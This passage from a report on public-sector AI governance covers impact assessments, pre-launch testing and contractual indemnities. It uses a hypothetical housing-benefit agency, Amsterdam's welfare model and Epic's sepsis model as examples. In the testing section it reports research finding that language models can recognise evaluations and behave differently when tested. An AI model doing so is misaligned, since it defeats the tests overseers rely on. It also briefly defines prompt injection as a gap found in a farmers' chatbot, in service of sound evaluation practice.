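The ministry released an updated version of the IAMA in February 2026. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the new version is simpler, has a separate guidance document and marks the questions that relate to Article 27. The Dutch government still presents it as a tool for dialogue, not a checklist. A Dutch agency could therefore hold the discussion first and use the results to complete the EU form.

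ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is an international standard that gives voluntary guidance on AI impact assessment to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It covers the assessment process, such as when to assess, who is responsible, who approves the result and when to review it. It also covers the content, including the system's purpose, data, affected parties, benefits and harms, as well as unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, which Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not list separately. A vendor with customers in several countries could use the standard to prepare one set of facts for all of them.

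The standard contains recommendations rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified as conforming to it. An organisation can be certified to a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that this certification covers an organisation's governance and documentation, not how its systems behave. A certified vendor could still sell the agency a system that misreads payslips.

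### What assessments have changed

The Netherlands has tested its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) on real projects. In 2023 the interior ministry commissioned Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of government IT specialists, to guide public bodies through the assessment. The OECD's *Pilots for the Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2025) counts 16 pilots, while *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 15. In *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025) use their experience of facilitating 15 assessments to recommend how others should run them. According to Utrecht University's Data School (2025), they also want an informal community in which organisations can share practical advice. The purpose is to ensure that people who decide about algorithms are well informed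 and document their decisions.

That is a more modest aim than reducing harm, and it suits this evidence. The researchers were describing sessions they had facilitated themselves, in a project meant to promote the tool. Their experience is useful to anyone planning an assessment, but it cannot show that citizens suffered fewer errors afterwards, or that a public body working without facilitators would have had equally good discussions.

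Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas carried out 13 light assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the assessors identified material risks in every system. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended improving the balance of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before any public release. These changes cost little because the tool was at an early stage.

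Another assessment covered a chatbot that gives advice to farmers in Kenya and India. Its developers had put serious work into checking its answers, but they had no structured defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text to manipulate a chatbot. They also had no plan for AI incidents. A team concentrating on accuracy can easily miss such gaps.

The assessors found risks in all 13 systems, but experienced assessors can probably find something to improve in almost any system. There was also no comparison group to show what the developers would have found alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, reporting on their own organisation's work, say the assessments helped teams to take concrete action, but they do not give the share of recommendations that teams adopted. They acknowledge that adopting the recommendations did not earn a team a certificate, better funding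 or an advantage in procurement.

The best-documented change came in San José, California, where a newspaper intervened halfway through the assessment. In July 2023 the city council told staff to study whether object detection could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city put cameras on a municipal vehicle in one district and let companies train their software on the images. The software looked for potholes and illegal dumping, but also for tents and vehicles people were living in.

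The city's digital privacy office was already working on an assessment with the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at Data & Society, a US research institute. Residents who took part feared that the city would use the technology to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Then, in 2024, *The Guardian* put the pilot on its front page. After a public outcry, the city dropped its plans to detect lived-in vehicles and encampments and concentrated on road safety (Young and Kneese, 2025, *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*).

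The article probably caused the city to drop the most dangerous part of the pilot. Residents had already raised similar objections in the assessment, but the city changed course only after the story appeared. The assessment probably influenced what the city did instead, because road safety had emerged as a priority for residents in the sessions. Its effect on the decision to stop looking for homeless people is impossible to measure because it was unfinished when the article came out. The city might have made the same decision after reading the results, or it might have ignored them.

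Young and Kneese work for the institute that ran the assessment, which gave them a reason to exaggerate its influence. Their account is more believable because they give the newspaper much of the credit. City staff told them that the assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article if it had been public or if the findings had come out earlier. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* page similarly concludes from San José and two other pilots that findings have influence when there is outside pressure, for example from the press or a legal mandate.

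Decision makers may also ignore an assessment because it is hard to read. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested a short alternative with 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Participants received either a full assessment report or a card summarising the system's risks and benefits, and wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The housing agency could give such a card to its senior managers. But the experiment tested how well people used a list of harms that someone else had prepared, not whether a tool helps people to foresee harms, which is the harder part of an assessment. Bogucka and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 AI auditing tools which found that discovering harms had received far less attention than measuring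 technical performance.

Canada's published impact assessments contain departments' answers to a questionnaire and their planned safeguards. The questionnaire does not include error rates from before and after the assessment, so a researcher could not tell from it alone whether the assessment had helped anyone.

### How assessments fail

Article 27 leaves deployers to assess themselves. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report for a Spanish consumer federation, objects that the law imposes few procedural requirements apart from submitting the form. A team that wants to launch its system has a reason to rate the risks as low. A reader should be suspicious of an assessment if the ratings have no evidence behind them, if every contributor works for the project or the vendor, and if nobody seems to have disagreed.

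Independent review is the usual safeguard. The US memorandum requires a reviewer who did not help develop the system, although that person still works for the same agency. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) argues that its members are well placed to advise on these assessments. But even capable outside reviewers need access to the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it, so it published its method and human rights findings instead.

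An impact assessment can be pointless if it starts too late. Article 27 requires the assessment before deployment, which may be long after the agency has signed a three-year contract worth €900,000. By then, rejecting the system would mean admitting to an expensive mistake. Readers can often spot this problem from the dates in the document, a discussion of alternatives that compares only different settings of the same product, or a list of measures that require nothing from the vendor. It is better to start before the purchase, and organisations can use the FRAIA while they are still considering whether to develop or buy an algorithm. The housing agency could then make the payslip repair a condition of the contract.

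Even an early assessment can turn into box-ticking, with typical sentences like "Appropriate human oversight will be in place." One way to test a passage is to replace the system's name with the name of the meeting-room software. If the passage still makes sense, it probably contains no real analysis. Russo Botero and Scott want assessors to discuss the particular context as well as fill in a closed questionnaire. I think they are right about the housing agency, though discussion takes more time and its results are harder for a regulator to compare across hundreds of organisations. The agency and the regulator would both benefit if the EU's final template combined standard questions with space for specific evidence, and if regulators sent back forms without any such evidence.

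A more basic difficulty is that the assessor chooses what counts as harm. In the Latin American children's system, officials presented the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the developers had trained the system to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated the child from the family. They chose that event because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without entering such a programme. The system therefore tended to overlook children whom the authorities had never reached, and an assessor who accepted the developers' definition would have overlooked them too.

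Reviewers of a finished assessment can check whether it lists harms that people suffer or only things that the organisation happens to record. If the housing agency lists "more appeals" and "damage to reputation" but not eviction, it has assessed the risk to itself. Involving claimants can correct this. Participants in Data & Society's pilots did not need technical knowledge to question a system's purpose, and they identified harms that a technical audit alone would miss, including the risk of retraumatising survivors of gender-based violence. But consultation can be a formality. If a document names the groups consulted but not what they objected to or how the agency responded, readers have no reason to think that those groups had any influence.

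Publishing an assessment makes all of these faults easier for outsiders to find. Without publication, they may be unable to tell whether anything changed. Eticas delivered its audit of the children's system in March 2020 with a full set of recommendations. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard cannot say whether anyone adopted any of the recommendations.

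Evidence about outcomes is lacking partly because of how organisations write assessments. If the housing agency writes that the risk of wrong refusals is "low after mitigation", nobody can later prove it wrong. If it predicts 40 wrong refusals a year among people with two employers, and a check after the first year suggests 200, the assessment was wrong and the agency needs to find out why. Researchers could collect such predictions from many agencies and check how accurate they were. This would show whether assessors can foresee harm, though it would not prove that assessments reduce it.

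An accurate assessment can still fail if nobody can act on it. Marlena Wisniak of ECNL told the Open Government Partnership webinar that an organisation can write an assessment in a way that obscures the harms and makes a harmful system look legitimate. She wants assessments to leave open the option of not deploying the system. Russo Botero and Scott likewise want participants to be able to halt or refuse deployment when the organisation cannot justify the system's effect on people's rights. Under Article 27, the deployer notifies the regulator of the results but does not have to wait for permission. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so national authorities may demand stricter scrutiny before deployment. Until they do, the agency that wants to use the housing-benefit system holds most of the power to stop it. If the agency's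 assessment form offers only "approve" and "approve with conditions", it rules out refusing deployment before the assessment begins.

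## Testing a system before it is used

An impact assessment can identify wrong refusals as a risk, but the housing agency has to test the system to find out how often they happen. A vendor may supply its own test results, but these describe other organisations' cases and may count a different kind of error. Before launch, the agency needs to choose which kind of error to measure, determine the correct decision for a sample of its own claims, and decide what result would stop the launch.

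### Choosing the error

The agency's main concern is wrong refusals, but these are only 1% of all claims, so they barely affect overall accuracy. A system that approved every claim would be 91% accurate and would never wrongly refuse anyone. The agency therefore also needs a limit on wrong approvals, or a vendor could pass the test with a system that approves almost every claim.

Comparing groups requires another choice. The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation and shared the code and summary results with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were as follows.

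| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with sound applications whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the second. The city decided to equalise the third measure to spread needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports explains that when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another.

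The housing agency should therefore choose its measure before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could pick whichever one makes the system look best. The fourth measure is probably the most relevant to housing benefit, because it is the chance that the system refuses a household that is entitled to the money. To calculate it, the agency has to check some approvals as well as refusals.

### Establishing the right answers

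An agency can test a system against past decisions it already has on file, but those decisions include officers' mistakes. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations and admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

A better method is for two experienced officers to decide each test claim separately, from the original documents and without seeing the system's decision. A third officer settles disagreements, and the agency should record how often they occur. If the first two officers disagree on 8% of the refusals, some of the system's apparent errors may be cases where the benefit rules are unclear, and the agency may need to clarify the rules before attributing those errors to the system.

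### How many cases to check

Take the earlier example of a random sample of 400 refusals, and suppose the experts decide them afresh and find 40 wrong, or 10%. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, gives

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.029

or about 2.9 percentage points. The true rate probably lies between 7.1% and 12.9%, which over a year's 10,000 refusals means between 710 and 1,290 households. To halve the margin, the agency would need four times as many cases.

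For small groups the margin is much wider. If 40 of the 400 refusals concern single parents and four of those are wrong, the rate is again 10%, but the margin is about 9.3 points. The formula is also unreliable with so few errors, and a more exact method gives a range of roughly 3% to 24%. This evidence is too weak for the agency to report that single parents fare no worse than anyone else. The agency should draw extra cases from the groups its assessment identified as at risk. It would need about 400 refusals from each group for a margin of 2.9 points, and would then weight the results so that the extra cases did not distort the overall rate.

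Rare but severe errors need a different calculation. Suppose the experts check 300 refusals and find no wrongly refused family that was already facing eviction. If 1% of all refusals were errors of this kind, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 100 such families a year. If each lost €20,000, as in the earlier eviction example, the total would be €2 million, as much as the system's 1,000 ordinary wrong refusals cost.

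The individual errors can be more useful than the rate. Suppose that, instead of the payslip fault in the earlier examples, the system counts everything a self-employed claimant's business takes in as income, without subtracting expenses, and that this explains 12 of the 40 wrong refusals. At that rate, the fault would account for 300 of the 1,000 wrong refusals a year and cost households €600,000, although with so few errors in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 160 to 440. Once the vendor has fixed the fault, 700 wrong refusals a year would remain, at a cost of €1.4 million. The experts should then test the repair on new claims from self-employed people, because a repair designed around 12 known cases may not work on others.

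This kind of test is fairly cheap. If two experts each spend an hour on every claim, reviewing 400 claims takes 800 hours, about half a year of one officer's time, and costs about €24,000.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

An agency that has already announced a launch date will be inclined to accept whatever result it gets, so it should write down the pass mark before the test. Suppose the agency decides that no more than 12% of refusals may be wrong. A result of 10%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, passes if only the estimate counts but fails if the whole range has to be below 12%. With 1,600 cases, the same 10% would have a range of 8.5% to 11.5% and pass under either rule.

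Under the first rule, claimants bear the uncertainty of a small test. The stricter rule shifts that uncertainty to the vendor, who then has a reason to pay for a larger test.

The obvious baseline for the pass mark is the error rate of the officers the system would replace. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that many AI evaluations lack such a baseline and that some reports omit even basic expressions of uncertainty, such as error bars.

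### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why buyers should test a system on their own cases. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

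*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores of a widely used sepsis model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. It generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors had noticed many of these cases themselves, and the model picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

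Part of the gap between the sepsis model's claimed and measured accuracy came from Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis, which one of the researchers called "imprecise" in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with individual results from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

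In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied this version at four US health systems, over 227,091 patient visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. This time, the results broadly supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

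Even so, one hospital could not safely copy another's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to send an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The AUC figures may be too high, because doctors were already receiving the alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis. But recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

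### Running the system silently

*STEP* (2026), a paper on AI for pathology, describes a silent trial, in which developers freeze the system and run it on live cases in the place where it will be used. Staff do not see its output, and it does not influence any decisions. The trial can reveal practical faults that do not appear in old data.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 on the original data to 0.50 in the silent trial, where it classed every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, though the new patients were also younger. Converting the files raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with new patients. The housing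 agency could have a similar problem if the vendor tested its system on scanned payslips but claimants sent phone photographs.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second Epic model silently on 198,494 visits in 2024 before considering whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, calculated the minimum sample size and fixed the criteria for choosing alert thresholds in advance. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

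Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were probably easy to rule out. Simple claims could improve the housing system's average in the same way, even if the system handled difficult ones badly.

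In the housing example, a three-month silent trial would cover about 25,000 claims and produce about 2,500 refusals for the experts to sample. Officers would make all the real decisions. The experts should also check some claims where the officers and the system agree, because both could be wrong. These checks would also reveal the officers' error rate, which the agency needs for its pass mark.

Medical researchers do not yet have formal guidelines for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials and finds that most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was true of the patients. An international project is now writing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use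 in medicine*.

### How many organisations test locally

In surveys of US hospitals, 82% of those that used predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had done so for bias, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias), but these shares had risen from 63% and 44% a year earlier. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were much more likely to evaluate accuracy than independent hospitals (76% against 41%).

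These figures probably overstate how many hospitals test before launch. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited responded. The survey also did not record when hospitals evaluated accuracy and bias, so some of those evaluations may have taken place after launch. A separate question covered evaluation or monitoring after launch, which 79% of the hospitals reported. Local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had developed their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers thought the likely reason was that building and testing a model require similar expertise. A small hospital that buys a model because it has no data scientists may have nobody to test it either.

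Hospitals have also very quickly taken up generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that the share using it rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, and that 85% of the hospitals using it had tools from developers other than their records supplier. A written summary is harder to test than a risk score because it can go wrong in many more ways.

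Some welfare agencies have done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### What tests can miss

Keller and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how well tests before launch predict what happens afterwards. Amsterdam's experience is discouraging. The city ran its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. After the developers reweighted the training data, most of the gap disappeared. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed the bias analysis as an advantage of the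 new approach.

In the summer of 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications for three months. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, although the model was supposed to reduce them. That November the city announced it was shelving the project. The threshold for flagging people was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations, but Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. By limiting the pilot to three months and measuring the results, the city avoided using a faulty model for years.

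Test results also reflect conditions at the time. Rents and benefit rules change, which is one reason to keep monitoring. A silent trial hides the system's output from staff, so it cannot show whether they would follow that output too readily or ignore it.

Parts of a system that each work well alone can cause harm when combined. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about late nights, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report. In the housing system, the document reader might return a blank when a photograph is blurred, and the eligibility software might then treat the blank as missing evidence and refuse the claim. The agency would find this fault only by testing the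 whole process, from the upload to the letter.

Systems built on language models can also give different answers to the same input. If such a system wrongly refuses a particular claim one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 20 runs have a 12% chance. One run per claim is enough to estimate the overall error rate, but the agency should run some claims several times to see whether identical households might get different decisions.

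A language model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model might then behave better than usual, or worse because it detects that its actions will have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports such recognition in experiments on 37 openly available models.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a model recognises that it is being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one team found little change in behaviour when models said they were being tested. But an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This matters more in tests of whether a model would deliberately misbehave than in tests of whether it can read a payslip. Still, the housing agency would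 do better to use real claims in a silent trial than invented ones with obviously fake names and addresses.

### When testing is worth the delay

Testing takes time, and the delay may harm claimants if the current service is worse than the new system. Suppose the housing agency has a three-year contract, and a three-month silent trial would reveal the fault affecting self-employed people. The table shows the total wrong refusals over the three years under each of the two earlier assumptions about the officers' record.

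| Choice | If officers wrongly refuse 1,500 a year | If officers wrongly refuse 400 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now and never find the fault | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Launch now and repair the fault after three months | 2,175 | 2,175 |
| Test for three months, then launch the repaired system | 2,300 | 2,025 |

Testing first is far better than never finding the fault. But if the officers have the weaker record, launching at once and repairing the system in use would spare 125 more households than waiting. That holds only if the agency finds the fault just as quickly after launch, when officers would no longer be deciding the same claims for comparison. If the officers have the stronger record, the agency should reconsider the whole project after the silent trial, because even the repaired system would wrongly refuse 700 households a year. The delay would also cost the agency €125,000 in officers'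 pay.

Hospitals face a similar choice with Epic's sepsis models. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the first model in August 2025, although the second did better at all four health systems they studied. A hospital using the first model has good reason to test the second quickly, while one using neither has less to lose by waiting, especially as the researchers did not examine whether the second model saves lives.

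The housing agency could avoid most of the delay by letting the system approve claims immediately while officers decide all the claims it would refuse. At ten minutes each, 10,000 claims a year would occupy one officer, whose time would cost €12,500 for three months. Most entitled households would get their money sooner, and nobody would lose benefit because of an untested refusal. The agency would need to mix some claims that the system would approve into the officer's pile. Otherwise the officer would know that the system had marked every claim for refusal, and nobody would check for wrong approvals.

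## Allocating losses by indemnity and insurance

Even a well-tested system will make mistakes, and the housing agency may want someone else to cover the losses. It can ask the vendor for an indemnity or buy insurance. Both pay out after a loss, and their terms determine whether they also make errors less common.

### How an indemnity works

An indemnity's trigger is the kind of claim that obliges the vendor to pay. Most indemnities cover only claims by third parties, meaning people outside the contract, such as a household that sues the agency over a wrong refusal. The hours that officers spend correcting refusals are the agency's own loss. To recover that cost, the agency would usually have to show that the vendor broke another term, such as a warranty, which is a promise about the product itself.

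Whether an indemnity covers a loss also depends on what the claim is about. Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output*, a law firm's advice to start-ups, separates infringement risk from content risk. Infringement risk is that training data or outputs violate someone's copyright or trademark, while content risk comes from what the output says. A wrong refusal is a content risk, so an indemnity limited to infringement would not cover it.

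ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* reproduces a clause that excludes from the indemnity any claim caused by the customer modifying the system or combining it with data or software that the vendor had not approved. If the housing agency linked the system to its own tenancy database and mismatched records led to refusals, a vendor with a similar clause could decline to pay.

The customer also has to meet conditions. In another of the firm's samples, it must report a claim promptly, cooperate, and let the vendor have primary control of the defence and any settlement. An agency that wanted to apologise and pay a household quickly might have to wait while the vendor's lawyers disputed the claim. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* recommends a further exclusion for customers who skip an agreed safeguard, such as human review. If the housing agency had promised that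 officers would check every refusal, and they stopped during a busy winter, it could lose its cover just as errors increased.

Contracts usually cap recovery even on a valid claim. According to Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, most AI vendor agreements limit the vendor's total liability, including indemnities, to 12 months of fees. Some health care contracts set a higher limit, or "supercap", for dangerous uses.

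An indemnity protects an agency only if the vendor can pay. If a vendor with €4 million in assets has sold the same faulty system to 20 agencies, and each has a valid claim for €300,000, the vendor owes €6 million and cannot pay all of it. Insurance might pay the rest, but Honigman warns that vendors' policies often exclude the risks that their indemnities cover.

### What AI vendors promise

The indemnities that the largest AI companies publish are mainly about intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated in November, indemnifies businesses that use its models through its programming interface against third-party claims that their use or distribution of an output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity does not apply if the business knew or should have known of the problem. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists other exclusions,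 including outputs generated from material that the customer had no right to use, trademark claims over outputs used in trade, and the Prompt-to-Voice feature.

Law Insider's *Claims Against Customer Sample Clauses* reproduces an Anthropic indemnity that expressly covers both the data used to train its models and the models' outputs. In early 2024 the company excluded outputs that customers had modified or combined with other companies' technology, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. That is a large exclusion for businesses that buy a model to build it into something else. Microsoft and Google announced similar copyright promises in 2023, and Microsoft required customers to use its content filters.

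If the housing vendor had built its system on one of these models, the copyright indemnity might help with a claim that a refusal letter copied someone's text, but it would not help with a claim that the refusal was wrong. ArentFox Schiff reports that some vendors now cover claims over defamation, privacy or regulatory breaches in outputs, but customers often have to negotiate for this coverage and accept further exclusions.

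A contract survey suggests that AI vendors also promise less about performance than other software companies do. Mack's article for Stanford's CodeX centre, *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, used data from TermScout, which rates and certifies technology contracts.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor warrants that the product complies with its documentation | 17% | 42% |
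| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Contract caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

Only 33% of the AI contracts indemnified customers against third-party intellectual property claims.

TermScout's data came from thousands of IT agreements, but Mack does not say how many were AI contracts, how TermScout chose them or when the vendors wrote them. If the AI contracts were a random sample of only 50, the margin of error on the 17% figure would be about 10 percentage points. The gap in documentation warranties would still be convincing, but the small difference in liability caps could easily be chance. The figures also count contracts, not customers, so a giant vendor's terms might count no more than a start-up's.

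Vendors could warrant that no more than 12% of refusals in an agreed sample will be wrong. They argue that AI outputs are too unpredictable for strict warranties, which is a fair objection to promising that every decision will be right but does not rule out a limit on the error rate.

### What the housing agency would recover

Suppose the agency has negotiated an unusually generous indemnity that covers wrong refusals, capped at one year's fee of €300,000. The vendor accepts every valid claim, and there are no legal costs. The agency pays every household that claims, then bills the vendor.

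| Households that claim | Agency pays out | Vendor reimburses | Share of all households' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | €100,000 | €100,000 | 5% |
| 150 | €300,000 | €300,000 | 15% |
| 1,000 | €2 million | €300,000 | 15% |

In every row, the system wrongly refuses 1,000 households. If only 50 sue, the other 950 bear losses of €1.9 million, and a higher cap would not help them. If all 1,000 sue, the agency has to pay €1.7 million itself.

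The agency could recover less in practice. Part of a household's €2,000 loss is likely to be benefit that the agency would have owed even if the system had worked perfectly, and the vendor could reasonably refuse to reimburse that part.

### Who has a reason to prevent errors

The economic case for liability is that a company which pays for the harm it causes will prevent it whenever prevention costs less. Suppose the vendor could repair the payslip fault, which causes 400 wrong refusals a year, at a one-time cost of €250,000. The table shows how much the repair would save the vendor in indemnity payments over a three-year contract.

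| Indemnity and claims | Payments without the repair | Payments with the repair | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 5% of wrongly refused households claim | €300,000 | €180,000 | €120,000 |
| All claim, with a cap of €300,000 a year | €900,000 | €900,000 | €0 |
| All claim, with no cap | €6 million | €3.6 million | €2.4 million |

The repair saves the vendor more than it costs only in the last row. With the cap, the vendor owes the maximum whether or not it repairs the fault, so it has less reason to act when there are many claims than when there are few. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the same problem in 1986 for injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. They have too little reason to take care because they cannot lose more than they own. A vendor might still repair the fault to keep its customers, but that depends on customers learning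 about it.

Without the cap, a vendor that expected to pay €2 million a year would need to charge at least €2.3 million, or about €1.6 million if it made the repair. The agency might reject both offers, but the quotes would help it compare the system with having officers decide every claim. If officers had the stronger of the two records assumed earlier, that alternative would cost €1.3 million including households' losses, which is less than even the repaired system. The system looks cheaper at the original fee of €300,000 because households bear most of the cost.

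Fully protecting the agency also creates moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else pays for the consequences. In the earlier example, having officers decide the claims of people with two employers cost €20,000 a year and prevented 360 wrong refusals. If 5% of those households would have claimed compensation, the agency saves €36,000, which is more than the checks cost. With a full indemnity, it saves nothing and still pays the €20,000. If it stops the checks for that reason, households lose €720,000 through wrong refusals.

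Insurers usually respond to moral hazard by making the customer bear part of the loss or by requiring precautions as a condition of cover. If the housing agency had to pay the first €1,500 of each claim, the checks would save it €27,000 and would again be worth their cost. But the indemnity would then cover only a quarter of each €2,000 claim.

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that accident costs should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. If the vendor had only one customer, that might be the customer agency, because three years of officers' checks would cost €60,000 and the vendor's repair would cost €250,000. If the vendor had five such customers, their checks would cost €300,000 in total, so the single repair would be cheaper. The cheapest avoider of the same fault can therefore change as more agencies adopt the product. Households are almost never the cheapest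 avoiders, since they cannot inspect the software or choose another housing agency.

Morgan Lewis proposes a similar rule for contracts. The vendor should be responsible for whether its product meets the specification and passed proper tests, and the customer for the data it supplies, its own modifications and its use of the results. This would work fairly well for the payslip fault, but it would be harder to apply if the system misread a blurred photograph that the agency had told claimants was acceptable. The parties would need to agree in advance on the minimum image quality the vendor's system had to handle.

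### Where transfer works best

The case for an indemnity is strongest for copyright claims. The vendor chose the training data and knows how it was obtained, while the customer usually cannot inspect it. Money can generally compensate a copyright owner, and publishers and record companies have lawyers who look for infringements. A vendor that promises to pay for these claims can therefore reduce them and has a realistic prospect of receiving them.

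The usual exclusions also make some sense here, because a customer that deliberately asks for a copy of a protected work controls that risk better than the vendor does. Honigman advises customers to demand copyright indemnities outside the general cap, and one version of OpenAI's business terms exempted indemnities from its 12-month limit.

These promises may still cost vendors little, because copyright owners often sue the AI company directly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors US$1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. The risk of such a suit gave it good reason to be careful about its sources, whether or not it had indemnified its customers.

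Copying the structure of a copyright indemnity into the housing contract would do much less for households that are wrongly refused. Many do not know that software made the mistake, few can afford a lawyer, and a payment two years later does not restore a lost home.

### Insurance for AI losses

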